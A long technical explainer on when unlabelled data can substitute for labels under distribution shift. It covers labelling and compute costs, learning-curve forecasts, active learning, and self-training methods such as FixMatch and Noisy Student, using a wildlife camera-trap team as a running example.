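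Collecting target-domain data to label may also require travel. Cordts and colleagues spent several months driving through 50 cities, and recalibrated their cameras before each recording session. They did not record in heavy rain or snow, so a team that needs those conditions would have to record its own data. Recordings of patients or identifiable members of the public may require consent or ethical approval, which can take longer than the labelling.

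### What unlabelled data cost

Collecting unlabelled data from the target domain requires the same travel and permissions as collecting labelled data. Unless the wildlife team already has cameras at the new sites, it must pay for the trip whether or not anyone labels the images.

Storage is cheap by comparison. The 819,120 unlabelled photographs in the WILDS camera-trap dataset would take up about 1.6 terabytes at 2 megabytes each. Storing them would cost about $230 a month at $0.14 per gigabyte per month, the rate in one example from AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI pricing*.

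Filtering takes more work because a camera-trap archive contains empty frames, near-identical bursts and people walking past, all of which the team may want to remove. Models can do much of this. In *The Common Objects Underwater (COU) Dataset for Robust Underwater Object Detection* (2025), a general-purpose segmentation model took 0.56 seconds per image on a laptop graphics chip. At that speed, one pass over the WILDS photographs would take about 127 hours. Someone would still have to check a sample of the discarded images.

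Training compute is a larger expense. AWS charges $10.18 an hour for a machine with four mid-range graphics processors (GPUs), so a 24-hour training run costs about $244 and twenty runs to tune a method cost about $4,900. In AWS's own example, four such machines cost $29,374 for a month. The supervised baseline needs tuning runs too, so only the extra compute is a cost of using unlabelled data. Generating pseudo-labels adds to that compute. *AmodalBox* (2026) needed about 50 hours on four Nvidia B200 chips to produce 3D boxes for the training set of nuScenes, a driving dataset, and 156 hours for a larger one from Waymo. At an assumed $5 per chip per hour, those runs would cost about $1,000 and $3,100.

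Engineering time may well cost more than all of these. Al-Hamadani allows $300 of engineering time for tuning an ordinary detector. Self-training adds a teacher to train, pseudo-labels to filter and more settings to tune, and it may not produce a better model. If the work takes an engineer one month at $100 an hour, it costs $16,000. This cost is largely fixed, whereas a labelling bill grows in proportion to the number of images. The same $16,000 would buy 320,000 tags at Roboflow's price, but only about 360 to 710 street photographs labelled to the Cityscapes standard at crowd-worker rates.

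## What more labelled data buys

A learning curve plots a model's error against the number of labelled examples in its training set. Error usually falls steeply over the first labels and then levels off, and a power law describes much of that fall:

error = *a* × *n*⁻ᵇ

Here *n* is the number of labels, *a* sets the height of the curve and *b* sets its steepness. Taking logarithms gives log(error) = log *a* − *b* log *n*, which is a straight line with slope −*b*, so a team can estimate *b* from measured points. Halving the error takes 2^(1/*b*) times as many labels, which is four times as many if *b* is 0.5 and 1,024 times as many if it is 0.1.

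The results of Beery and colleagues at new sites, restated as errors, were 19.4% with a quarter of their training photographs, 17.0% with half and 16.6% with all of them. A line through the three points has a *b* of about 0.11, so halving the 16.6% error would take about 475 times as many photographs of the same kind. If the wildlife team had this curve and 10,000 labels, cutting its error by one point would take about 7,400 more labels, which would cost $370 at Roboflow's price for a tag. The team could use the curve to convert any other improvement into labels, so training on unlabelled photographs would be worth about 7,400 labels if it cut the error by one point.

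Such estimates can change greatly with the choice of data points. Using only the first two of the same three points gives a *b* of 0.19, so halving the error would take 38 times as many photographs. Using only the last two gives 0.034, so it would take more than 500 million times as many. On a test set of 1,000 photographs, each of the three error rates would have a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points, far more than the 0.4-point difference between the last two.

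### Forecasting from a pilot

*How Much More Data Do I Need?* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) uses a learning curve to estimate how many more labels to buy. A team labels a pilot set, trains the model on up to ten nested subsets of it, and scores each version on the same validation images. The team then fits a curve to the scores and estimates the smallest number of labels needed to reach the target score. After buying those labels, it retrains the model, adds the new score to the curve and, if the model still falls short, repeats the calculation.

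They tried four curve shapes on image classification, object detection and segmentation, and found that a curve can predict accuracy well but still misjudge how many images are needed. On ImageNet, reaching 67% accuracy took about 900,000 images. Curves fitted to the first 600,000 predicted the accuracy at 900,000 to within 1 to 6 points, but misjudged the number of images needed by 120,000 to 310,000. Where the curve is nearly flat, a small error in accuracy becomes a large error in the number of images. With a pilot of a tenth of ImageNet, an arctangent curve had an average accuracy error of 3.2 points, against 23.9 for the power law, but the arctangent curve overestimated the images needed by a factor of five, at about 4.5 million.

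The other three shapes, including the power law, usually underestimated the number of images needed. Mahmood and colleagues corrected this by aiming slightly above the real target, with the margin tuned on an earlier dataset, and by collecting images in up to five rounds. The table shows how many images a power-law plan collected, as a multiple of the minimum needed. Each figure is the lowest across a range of target scores, so a value below 1 means the plan missed at least one target.

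| Task | One round | One round, raised target | Five rounds, raised target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | 0.43 | 1.16 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-100 classification | 0.53 | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| Object detection (VOC) | 1.08 | 6.42 | 2.03 |
| Street-scene segmentation (BDD100K) | 0.49 | 2.45 | 1.48 |
| Overhead-view segmentation (nuScenes) | 0.58 | 24.58 | 1.07 |

Raising the target can be very expensive if all the labels are bought in one round, as the last row shows. These results come from simulations on existing datasets, and they leave out the delay and setup cost of each round.

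The pilot also has to be large enough. *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* (Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2023) fitted curves to as few as one to five examples per class. In one example, the power law's estimate was 12 times the number of images the model needed. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, but the learning curve bends while examples are scarce and straightens out only later. The paper instead fits a curve that bends and then runs straight, and uses a second model, trained on learning curves from other datasets, to predict where the straight part begins. This reduced the error in forecast accuracy by an average of 37% over 16 classification datasets, though the plain power law was still better on four of them. The paper also capped each purchase at the point where the forecast became too uncertain. With this cap, the same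 example took two rounds and ended with 1.2 times as many images as the model needed.

A forecast of how many labels are needed applies to one model and one class. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues, 2025) fitted power laws to chest X-ray classifiers trained on fewer than 50 positive scans per condition, to estimate how many positives each would need to reach a ROC-AUC of 0.90. ROC-AUC is the chance that a model scores a random diseased scan above a random healthy one. For pulmonary fibrosis, the estimate was 8, 24, 104 or 2,545 scans, depending on which pre-trained network the classifier used. For rib fractures, it ranged from 92 to over a million.

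Nechaev and colleagues conclude that about 50 cases are enough for a reliable forecast, but some of their own results look doubtful. For collapsed lung tissue, the fit for one network predicted that it would reach 0.90 with 67 positive scans, but it reached only 0.81 with all the available training data. The forecast was therefore too optimistic, unless the dataset held very few such scans. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) also describes the accuracy of such extrapolation as variable.

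*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured learning curves for 28 types of model on 265 datasets and found that about 14% departed significantly from the expected shape. In some, error rose to a peak before falling again, and in others it rose with more data and did not fall again. The share of such curves was 1.9% for gradient-boosted trees and 27.9% for simple neural networks. The datasets were tables of numbers, so these rates may not apply to images, but a team should be suspicious of a smooth forecast from only three or four points.

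These forecasts all assume that the next labels will come from the same source as the pilot. If the wildlife team trains on growing numbers of old-site photographs and tests at the new sites, its curve predicts only the value of more old-site photographs. To estimate the value of labels from the new sites, the team needs a separate pilot using labels from those sites.

### More images or more varied images

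More labels from the same source improve accuracy under shift only about as much as they improve accuracy in general. Taori and colleagues trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second, and then on subsets with 500, 250 and 125 of its 1,000 classes. Accuracy changed each time, but the models stayed on the baseline line, so their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change.

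Some models trained on other, larger datasets were more accurate under distribution shift than their standard test accuracy predicted. One trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. Size alone cannot explain this, because a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images scored −0.23. Taori and colleagues suggest that the diversity or quality of the labels might explain the difference. They also warn that they tested only random subsets smaller than ImageNet, so they could have missed an effect that appears only at larger sizes.

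The gains on ImageNetV2 were small. On ImageNet-R, a test of paintings, sculptures and other depictions of ImageNet objects, models trained on extra data had effective robustness of up to 29.1 points. Web collections contain many drawings and paintings while ImageNet has few, and much of the later debate has been about whether this difference explains such gains.

That debate centres on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match 400 million images with their accompanying text. Standard ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, and CLIP models lose about 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tests five possible causes of this difference: the number of images, the choice of images, the text used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the training objective.

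To isolate the effect of text, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the captions and another on the ordinary class labels, and the two had the same effective robustness. They then turned to 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does improve robustness. A model trained first on the images alone, then on crude labels made by searching the captions for class names, averaged 18.8% accuracy on the shifted tests, compared with 19.9% for CLIP training. Prompts and the training objective also made little difference, and Taori and colleagues had already found evidence against dataset size as the explanation. Fang and colleagues concluded that the robustness came from a more varied set of images.

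A model trained on a varied collection may do well simply because the collection contains pictures like those in the test. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, checked this on about 200 million images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, plus ImageNet's training photographs. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training photograph and deleted every image in the collection that was more similar. For a test made of sketches, this removed 8.3 million images and lowered accuracy from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on its standard test, would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches, so near-copies of the test images explained little of the larger collection's advantage.

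However, the deletions had left many other drawings in place. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) estimated that drawings, paintings and similar images still made up at least 6.4% of the filtered collection. They labelled 19,000 images by hand, trained a classifier to tell photographs from depictions, and used it to build a set of 57 million photographs. A CLIP model trained on this set scored 17.8% on drawings and paintings, while one trained on 57 million images sampled at random from the whole collection scored 39.6%. On photographs, the photograph-only model did slightly better, at 39.7% to 37.0%. The relative loss on depictions was about the same at every training size from 4 million to 57 million images. Most of CLIP's robustness to drawings therefore depended on having drawings in the training data, though not copies of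 the test drawings.

Newer work fits this picture, with some qualifications. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), a study of camera-based driving, compared training in one, two and three sets of driving conditions. Going from one to two raised accuracy in an unseen urban condition from 60.6% to 70.1% and lowered it in the original condition from 100% to 98.3%. With three, accuracy in another condition fell from 99.1% to 94.1%, so variety can lower accuracy where a model already does well. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four CLIP models with the same design and found that a larger, less filtered collection gave little protection against altered images, while careful selection from several sources helped consistently.

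*CLIMP* (2026) is a partial exception. With a different network design, it beat a CLIP model trained on a dataset 167 times larger, but on only one of five shifted tests. Its average gain over the best conventional design was 2.0 points.

### Labels from the target domain

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) measured the value of variety and of target data in one experiment. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, they trained CLIP models on mixtures of similar size and tested them on sketches of a fixed set of classes.

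| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost all photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs, clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same styles, plus sketches of other classes among the possible answers | 28.1% |
| The same styles, plus sketches of classes that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| The same styles, plus sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

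Variety without any sketches added 10.6 points, and sketches of the right classes added another 14.2. The third row shows the risk of incomplete target data. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to assume any sketch must show one of the classes it had seen sketched, and the fourth row supports this. The wildlife team could create the same problem by labelling only the badgers and foxes at its new sites, because the classifier might then treat a new-site background as evidence for one of those two species. Labelling some examples of every species found there would be safer.

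Source labels help less than target labels because they mainly teach a model which cues work under source conditions. Once the model has learned those cues, another thousand source examples refine the same ones, some of which fail in the target. Error on the target therefore behaves more like *a* × *n*⁻ᵇ + *c*, where *c* is the error that remains however many source labels the team buys. Target labels can reduce *c* because they show which cues still work and how common each class is in the new conditions. That may be why a single slide from the target hospital helped Koh and colleagues' tumour classifier so much.

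Source data still reduce the number of target labels needed. When Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues started from a larger set of photographs, their models needed far fewer drawings to reach a given accuracy on drawings. Replacing 13 million of the 57 million photographs with depictions raised accuracy on depictions from 17.8% to 40.8% and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a percentage point. For the wildlife team, this suggests keeping its old labels and spending new money on labelling data from the new sites.

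The advantage of more labels is greatest when the team knows where it will use the system. The tumour classifier improved on slides from the same hospital as its extra labels. A team that moves its cameras to new sites every season should benefit more from a few labels from each of many sites than from many labels from one.

### Choosing which examples to label

In active learning, the model helps choose the examples that people label. The team trains on a small labelled set, runs the model over the unlabelled pool, labels the examples that a selection rule picks, and retrains. One common rule picks the examples the model is least confident about, and another picks a set that covers the pool as evenly as possible. A fair test compares the rule with choosing the same number of examples at random from the same pool.

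*The Speed-up Factor* (2026) measures the benefit of active learning as the number of labels random selection would need to reach the same performance, divided by the number active learning used. This ratio is 1 at the start, when both methods have the same labelled set, and returns to 1 once the whole pool is labelled. Any saving therefore comes between those points, and a team whose pool far exceeds its labelling budget has the most room to save. Only 26 of the 449 papers it surveyed stopped labelling when the model reached a set performance, so most published results do not directly show how many labels a method saves.

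A large saving in labels can correspond to only a small gain in accuracy. On the wildlife team's curve, with *b* at 0.11 and 10,000 labels, a speed-up of 1.5 would cut the error by only about 0.7 points, a difference that would be easy to miss with a modest test set.

Choosing examples that resemble the target data can work clearly better than choosing at random. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues removed up to half of their 200 million LAION images, starting with those least like the test images, and accuracy held steady or rose slightly. Removing the same number at random did more harm. The researchers measured similarity to the test images themselves, so a team that did the same would overestimate its own system's accuracy. The wildlife team could instead select images similar to unlabelled photographs from new sites, and keep its test photographs out of the selection. Selection should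 also help with rare species such as polecats, as it does when the team builds a test set.

Active learning can also do worse than random choice. A model trained on few labels, or on labels from other sites, may be confident but wrong about photographs from new sites, and a rule that selects low-confidence examples will skip those photographs. The rule may also select ten photographs from the same blurry burst. Uncertain examples tend to take longer to label, as ambiguous objects did for Penquitt and colleagues. If a rule picked mostly such objects, labelling half as many could still cost more.

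Active learning produces a different learning curve from random sampling, so a team that plans to use it should also use it in the pilot. Mahmood and colleagues repeated some of their forecasts with active learning on CIFAR-100 and had the same difficulties as with random sampling.

*How Many Labels Are Enough?* (2026) describes a planning tool for medical images, ALDA, that fits a curve to a pilot of each selection method:

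accuracy = *A*ₘₐₓ × [1 − (1 − δ)^((*B*/*k* + α)^β)]

*B* is the total number of labels and *k* the number bought per round. The fit estimates the gain per round (δ), the head start from the initial labels (α), how quickly returns diminish (β) and the accuracy at which the method levels off (*A*ₘₐₓ). The tool uses the curve to estimate whether a method can reach the required accuracy and what the labels would cost. If *A*ₘₐₓ is below the target, the method is forecast to miss it at any budget.

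## How self-training works

Instead of buying labels, the wildlife team could use self-training on its unsorted photographs. Self-training methods differ mainly in which pseudo-labels they keep and how they prevent the student from simply copying the teacher.

### Basic pseudo-labelling

A classifier gives each class a probability. Basic pseudo-labelling labels a photograph with its most probable class if that probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.95, and otherwise ignores the photograph for now. The model then trains on these labels alongside the human ones.

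Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels. For one photograph the usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the labelled class. This loss is 0.03 when *p* is 0.97 and 1.20 when *p* is 0.30.

Basic pseudo-labelling is limited because the same model produces both the label and the prediction from the same photograph. Any photograph that passes a confidence threshold of 0.95 already has a loss of at most −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, so training on it changes the model very little. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) reports that the method misclassified 49.78% of the test images on CIFAR-10 when trained with 250 labels.

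### FixMatch

Sohn and colleagues' own method, FixMatch, makes two altered copies of each unlabelled image. The weak copy is shifted slightly and sometimes flipped left to right. The strong copy goes through randomly chosen distortions, such as rotation or a change of contrast, and then loses a square patch. The model labels the weak copy, and if it is confident enough, it trains to give the same label to the strong copy. The loss on a batch of *N* unlabelled images is

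*L*ᵤ = (1/*N*) × Σ 1[*q*(*k*) ≥ τ] × (−ln *p*(*k*))

Here *k* is the class with the highest probability on the weak copy, *q*(*k*) is that probability, and *p*(*k*) is the probability of the same class on the strong copy. The term in square brackets is 1 if *q*(*k*) reaches the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The full loss is *L*ₛ + λ*L*ᵤ, where *L*ₛ is the ordinary loss on the labelled images and λ sets the weight of the loss on the unlabelled images.

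Suppose a batch has one labelled photograph and four unlabelled ones. The classes are badger, fox and deer, and τ is 0.95. All the probabilities are invented.

| Unlabelled photograph | Weak copy: badger, fox, deer | Pseudo-label | Same class on strong copy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | Badger | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.01, 0.96, 0.03 | Fox | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | None | – | 0 |
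| 4 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 | Deer | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The losses add up to 2.41, and dividing by four gives an *L*ᵤ of 0.60. If the labelled photograph shows a deer and the model gives "deer" a probability of 0.80, *L*ₛ is 0.22, and with λ at 1 the total is 0.82. Basic pseudo-labelling, which doesn't use the strong copies, would give an unlabelled loss of only 0.03 on the same four photographs.

If the fourth photograph really shows a badger, the model still trains on it as "deer", and such errors can compound because the same model labels the next batch. The third photograph adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the division by four. The unlabelled data therefore have little influence early in training, when few photographs pass the threshold, and more as the model becomes more confident.

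Sohn and colleagues trained with 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images per batch for about a million batches, with τ at 0.95 and λ at 1. Error on CIFAR-10 was 5.07% with 250 labels and 4.26% with 4,000. The best combination that Oliver and colleagues had found using the same network had an error of 13.13% with 4,000 labels.

*FlexMatch* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough estimate of how many labels the unlabelled images can replace. The network had an error of 4.62% when trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, while FixMatch, rerun for the same paper, had an error of 4.21% with 4,000 labels. By that measure, the unlabelled images were worth more than 46,000 labels, though the comparison favours FixMatch because the supervised model trained only on weakly altered images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, FixMatch had an error of 22.20% with 10,000 labels, compared with 19.30%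 for training on all 50,000 labels.

Sohn and colleagues changed parts of the recipe one at a time and found that several were essential. When they used weak copies for both labelling and training, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%. When they labelled the strong copies, training diverged. Small thresholds reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points, while raising the threshold to 0.97 or 0.99 did little harm, so the quality of the pseudo-labels mattered more than their number.

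When there are very few labels, it also matters which images people label. With one labelled image per class on CIFAR-10, FixMatch reached a median accuracy of 78% when those images were highly typical of their classes. With unusual images it reached 10%, which is no better than guessing. Sohn and colleagues identified the typical images using models trained on every label. A team without all those labels would have to rely on its ecologists' judgement instead.

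### Noisy Student in four steps

In FixMatch, one model is both teacher and student, so its first pseudo-labels come from a model that has learned almost nothing. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, found in early experiments that methods of this kind worked less well on ImageNet. Their own method finishes training the teacher before it labels anything:

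1. Train a teacher on the labelled images, adding noise during training.
2. Turn the noise off and use the teacher to label unaltered, unlabelled images.
3. Train a student that is at least as large as the teacher on both sets of images together, with noise.
4. Make the student the new teacher and go back to step 2.

With *m* labelled and *u* unlabelled images, the student in step 3 minimises

(1/*m*) × Σ loss(*y*, student(*x*)) + (1/*u*) × Σ loss(*ỹ*, student(*x̃*))

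where *y* is a human label, *ỹ* is the teacher's label for the unlabelled image *x̃*, and the student's predictions include the noise. The teacher's label can be "hard", meaning a single class, or "soft", meaning the full list of probabilities. Xie and colleagues mostly used soft labels because hard ones could lower accuracy on images that the teacher was unsure about.

The labelled images were the ImageNet training set, and the unlabelled images came from JFT, which has 300 million. Many JFT images don't belong to any ImageNet category, so Xie and colleagues filtered them. They labelled the whole collection with a small network trained on ImageNet and kept the images whose predicted label had a confidence above 0.3. From these they took up to 130,000 of the most confident images per class, and duplicated images in classes that had fewer. This gave 130 million training images, 81 million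 of them unique.

The threshold of 0.3 is far below FixMatch's 0.95. A low threshold is probably safer here because ImageNet has 1,000 classes rather than ten and soft labels keep the teacher's uncertainty. The same filter might remove most of the wildlife team's empty frames, but it would also tend to remove images of animals unlike those in the teacher's training data.

### Why noise and student size matter

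Without noise, a student that copied its teacher exactly would fit the soft labels perfectly, so training on the unlabelled images would not change it. Xie and colleagues therefore distorted the student's images and randomly switched off parts of its network. Under these harder conditions, the student has to match the predictions that the teacher made from clean images with its whole network.

EfficientNet-B5, a medium-sized network, reached 84.0% accuracy on ImageNet with labels alone. Self-training with 130 million unlabelled images raised this to 85.1%. Removing the noise from the student's unlabelled images cut the result to 84.3%, and adding noise to the teacher instead cut it to 84.4%. With only 1.3 million unlabelled images, the student without noise scored 83.2%, slightly below the 83.3% from labels alone in that comparison.

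A larger student has more capacity to learn from the extra images, but a larger network also does better without them. The EfficientNet family runs from B0, the smallest, to B7 and the much larger L2. Xie and colleagues compared students of different sizes under the same teacher:

| Teacher | Student of the same size | Next size up, as student | Next size up, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.9% | 79.5% | 79.2% |
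| B2 | 80.7% | 82.0% | 81.7% |
| B4 | 84.0% | 84.7% | 84.0% |

A student one size larger than its teacher beat the teacher by 0.7 to 1.6 points, but it beat the same network trained on labels alone by only 0.3 to 0.7 points. A supervised baseline of the student's size is therefore a better comparison than the teacher.

A team that needs a small, fast model can train it with a larger teacher instead. B4 reached 85.3% with the final L2 model as teacher, compared with 84.4% with a teacher of its own size. However, a large teacher is not always necessary. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) adapted small models to slides from new scanners. For the smaller of its two student networks, training on the unlabelled images without a large teacher gave 75% to 96% of the gain.

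### Results and computing cost

Xie and colleagues started with a B7 teacher and trained L2 students in three rounds. The students reached 87.6%, 88.1% and 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet. They doubled the number of unlabelled images per batch in the last round. The table compares the final model with L2 trained on ImageNet labels alone and with the best earlier models, which had learned from 3.5 billion Instagram images and their hashtags.

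| Test | L2, labels only | L2, Noisy Student | Hashtag-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 85.5% | 88.4% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet-A accuracy | 49.6% | 83.7% | 61.0% |
| ImageNet-C corruption error (lower is better) | 47.5 | 30.0 | 45.7 |
| ImageNet-P flip rate (lower is better) | 27.2 | 14.2 | 27.8 |

ImageNet-A is a set of photographs that a standard network, ResNet-50, misclassified. ImageNet-C adds artificial corruptions such as blur and fog, and ImageNet-P measures how often a prediction changes as an image changes slightly. These results were the best reported at the time and did much to make self-training popular.

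Training took a lot of compute. One run of L2, with 14 unlabelled images for every labelled one, took six days on a pod of Google's TPU chips with 2,048 cores, or about 295,000 core-hours. The final model needed three runs.

Accuracy still rose by 0.8 to 1.4 points for every network from B0 to B7 when the teacher and student were the same size and there was only one round of self-training. B4 reached 83.9% with a random sixteenth of the unlabelled set, about 8 million images, nearly the same as the 84.0% it reached with the full set. With about a million images it reached 83.4%, compared with 83.2% from labels alone. Xie and colleagues kept all 1.28 million ImageNet labels, so their results measure what unlabelled images add to a large labelled set and don't show how many labels those images could replace.

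### Where the robustness came from

Much of Noisy Student's 34-point gain on ImageNet-A probably comes from its higher ordinary accuracy, so the gain is weaker evidence than it seems that unlabelled data make a model robust. Taori and colleagues found that, for models better than ResNet-50, each extra point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. Noisy Student gained 2.9 points on ImageNet, which at that rate would account for at least 23 of the 34 points.

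On ImageNetV2, Noisy Student lost 7.5 points of accuracy, while a standard model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to lose 8.6, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points. Its effective robustness was higher on two video tests, at 2.4 and 7.4 points. These tests score a model on its worst prediction among similar neighbouring frames. Training a student to give the same answer to distorted images may well help with this kind of test, but the experiments do not separate that effect from the effect of having more images.

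The image pool may also matter. Although Xie and colleagues ignored JFT's labels, a collection built with labels is likely to contain more clear pictures of nameable objects than a set of camera trap images. The pool does not guarantee robustness, since the ResNet-101 trained on the same images with their labels had no effective robustness. Xie and colleagues also repeated the experiment with YFCC100M, a public collection of Flickr images, but tested only ordinary ImageNet accuracy. B7 reached 86.2%, compared with 86.4% using JFT and 85.0% using labelled images alone.

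Student size is another complication, because L2 has 480 million parameters and its first teacher had 66 million. The models in Taori and colleagues' collection allow a comparison with the network held fixed. Some are students that Yalniz and colleagues trained on pseudo-labelled Flickr images, and others also drew on Instagram hashtags. The table gives their effective robustness on ImageNetV2, in points:

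| Network | ImageNet labels only | With unlabelled images | With hashtagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.46 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.77 | 0.52 | 1.35 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 1.26 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×4d) | −0.13 | 0.48 | 1.41 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | −0.34 | 0.73 | 1.19 |

Unlabelled images added 0.3 to 1.3 points, and images with hashtags added more in every case, from 1.2 to 2.1 points. Ordinary ResNet-50 models in the same collection range from −0.77 to 0.31, so any single gain from unlabelled images could be due to chance variation in training. All five gains are positive, though, which suggests a real but small effect.

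### What later methods changed

Most later methods have kept FixMatch's basic design and changed how it decides which pseudo-labels to use. A fixed threshold can exclude nearly all examples of a difficult class, and FlexMatch addresses this by giving each class its own. It counts the unlabelled images that the model has confidently assigned to each class and divides by the count for the largest class to get β. The threshold for the class is then

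τ × β / (2 − β)

If the model has confidently found 8,000 badgers and 6,000 foxes, β for foxes is 6,000/8,000, or 0.75, and the threshold for foxes falls from 0.95 to 0.57. Lowering the threshold this way helped most where labels were scarce. On CIFAR-100 with four labels per class, error fell from 46.42% to 39.94%.

The rule assumes that classes are about equally common, so a small count means a class is hard to learn. In camera-trap data it may only mean that the animal is rare. With 160 confident polecat predictions, β is 0.02 and the threshold is about 0.01, so any photograph whose most likely class is "polecat" would pass. Zhang and colleagues suspect that FlexMatch did badly on SVHN because the dataset's digits are unevenly distributed. With 1,000 labels, its error was 6.72%, compared with 1.96% for FixMatch.

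Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *SoftMatch*, replaced the cut-off with a weight. They illustrate the problem with a toy dataset, on which FixMatch's threshold excluded about 71% of the correct pseudo-labels, while about 16% of the labels that FlexMatch used were wrong. SoftMatch tracks the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the model's confidence. An image with a confidence *c* above the mean gets full weight, and one below it gets

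exp(−(*c* − μ)² / 2σ²)

If μ were 0.85 and σ were 0.10, the third photograph in the example batch, with a confidence of 0.70, would get a weight of 0.32 instead of being ignored. SoftMatch also gives more weight to classes that the model predicts less often. The errors of the three methods were:

| Method | ImageNet, 100,000 labels | ImageNet, 400,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
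| FixMatch | 43.66% | 32.28% | 1.96% |
| FlexMatch | 41.85% | 31.31% | 6.72% |
| SoftMatch | 40.52% | 29.49% | 2.01% |

The length of training can matter more than the choice between these methods. Sohn and colleagues reported an error of 28.54% for FixMatch on ImageNet with a tenth of the labels, or about 128,000. That is 15 points lower than the table's figure for FixMatch with 100,000 labels, and the extra labels are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Zhang and colleagues say their ImageNet models had not finished training and they lacked the computing power to tune them further. A team with a limited budget could easily have the same problem.

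FreeMatch, another successor, adjusts its thresholds automatically during training. *CGMatch* (2025) reran FixMatch, FlexMatch and FreeMatch with the same networks and settings, and no method was best in every test. On STL-10, whose unlabelled images include objects outside the labelled classes, the error with the fewest labels was 40.81% for FixMatch, 24.41% for FlexMatch and 26.58% for FreeMatch. On SVHN, FixMatch had the lowest error at two of the three label counts.

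Three papers from 2026 try to improve on selecting pseudo-labels by the classifier's confidence alone. *Follow the Geometry, Not the Model* scores pseudo-labels by where images fall in a self-supervised model's feature space, because the confidence of a classifier trained on a handful of labels is unreliable. *CoVar* combines confidence with a measure of variance. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* tries to recover useful images that the confidence threshold rejects. It found that correcting their labels alone could lower accuracy, and that the best results came from also selecting which images to use.

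Too much noise can also reduce accuracy. *Decoupled Optimization for Teacher-Student Semi-Supervised Learning via a Pioneer Student* (2026) strengthened the distortions in FreeMatch on CIFAR-100 with two labels per class. The teacher's labels became much less reliable and accuracy fell sharply, although the result comes from a single run. The paper adds another student model to separate the heavily distorted training from the production of pseudo-labels. Noisy Student achieves a similar separation by training its teacher first, which requires a second full training run.

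## When unlabelled data help, do nothing or do harm

Unlabelled photographs help only if the way they group together is related to the species they show. If that link is strong, they can replace most of the labels a task would otherwise need. Without it they add little, and a method that assumes the link exists can do worse than the supervised baseline.

### When the groups match the labels

The best-known link is the cluster assumption, a form of the smoothness assumption under which most members of a group of similar inputs share a label.

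Mey and Loog (2022), in *Improved Generalization in Semi-Supervised Learning*, a survey of the theory, give an exact version for two classes. Every cluster takes the majority label of its labelled members. For cluster *i*, let δᵢ be its share of the data multiplied by |2*p* − 1|, where *p* is the proportion of its members that belong to the first class. With *m* labels, the expected error exceeds that of the best possible rule by at most

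2 × Σ δᵢ × exp(−*m* δᵢ² / 2)

Suppose two clusters each hold half the data, and 90% of each cluster has the same label. Then δ is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for both, and the bound on excess error is 1.6 × exp(−0.08*m*), which is 2.9 percentage points with 50 labels and 0.05 with 100. This is on top of the 10% that even the best rule gets wrong. In ordinary supervised learning the excess error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*m*, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many labels. The formula assumes that the team already knows the clusters. If the team has to estimate them, the number of unlabelled examples must grow exponentially with the number of labels to keep the fast rate.

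Castelli and Cover worked out the relative value of the two kinds of example in papers of 1995 and 1996. They assumed that the learner knows the distribution of inputs in each class, *p*₁ and *p*₂, but not which distribution belongs to which class or how common each class is. As Sinha and Belkin (2007), in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, state the result, the excess error with *m* labelled and *u* unlabelled examples is roughly

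(a constant) / *u* + exp(−*D* × *m*), where *D* = −ln(2√(η(1 − η)) × ∫√(*p*₁(*x*) *p*₂(*x*)) d*x*)

and η is the share of the first class. Take two equally common classes whose inputs follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. If their centres are four units apart, *D* is 2, so each extra label divides the second term by about 7.4. If they are two units apart, *D* is 0.5 and each label divides it by only 1.6. Doubling the unlabelled data merely halves the first term. A few labels therefore do their job quickly, and after that the amount of unlabelled data limits accuracy.

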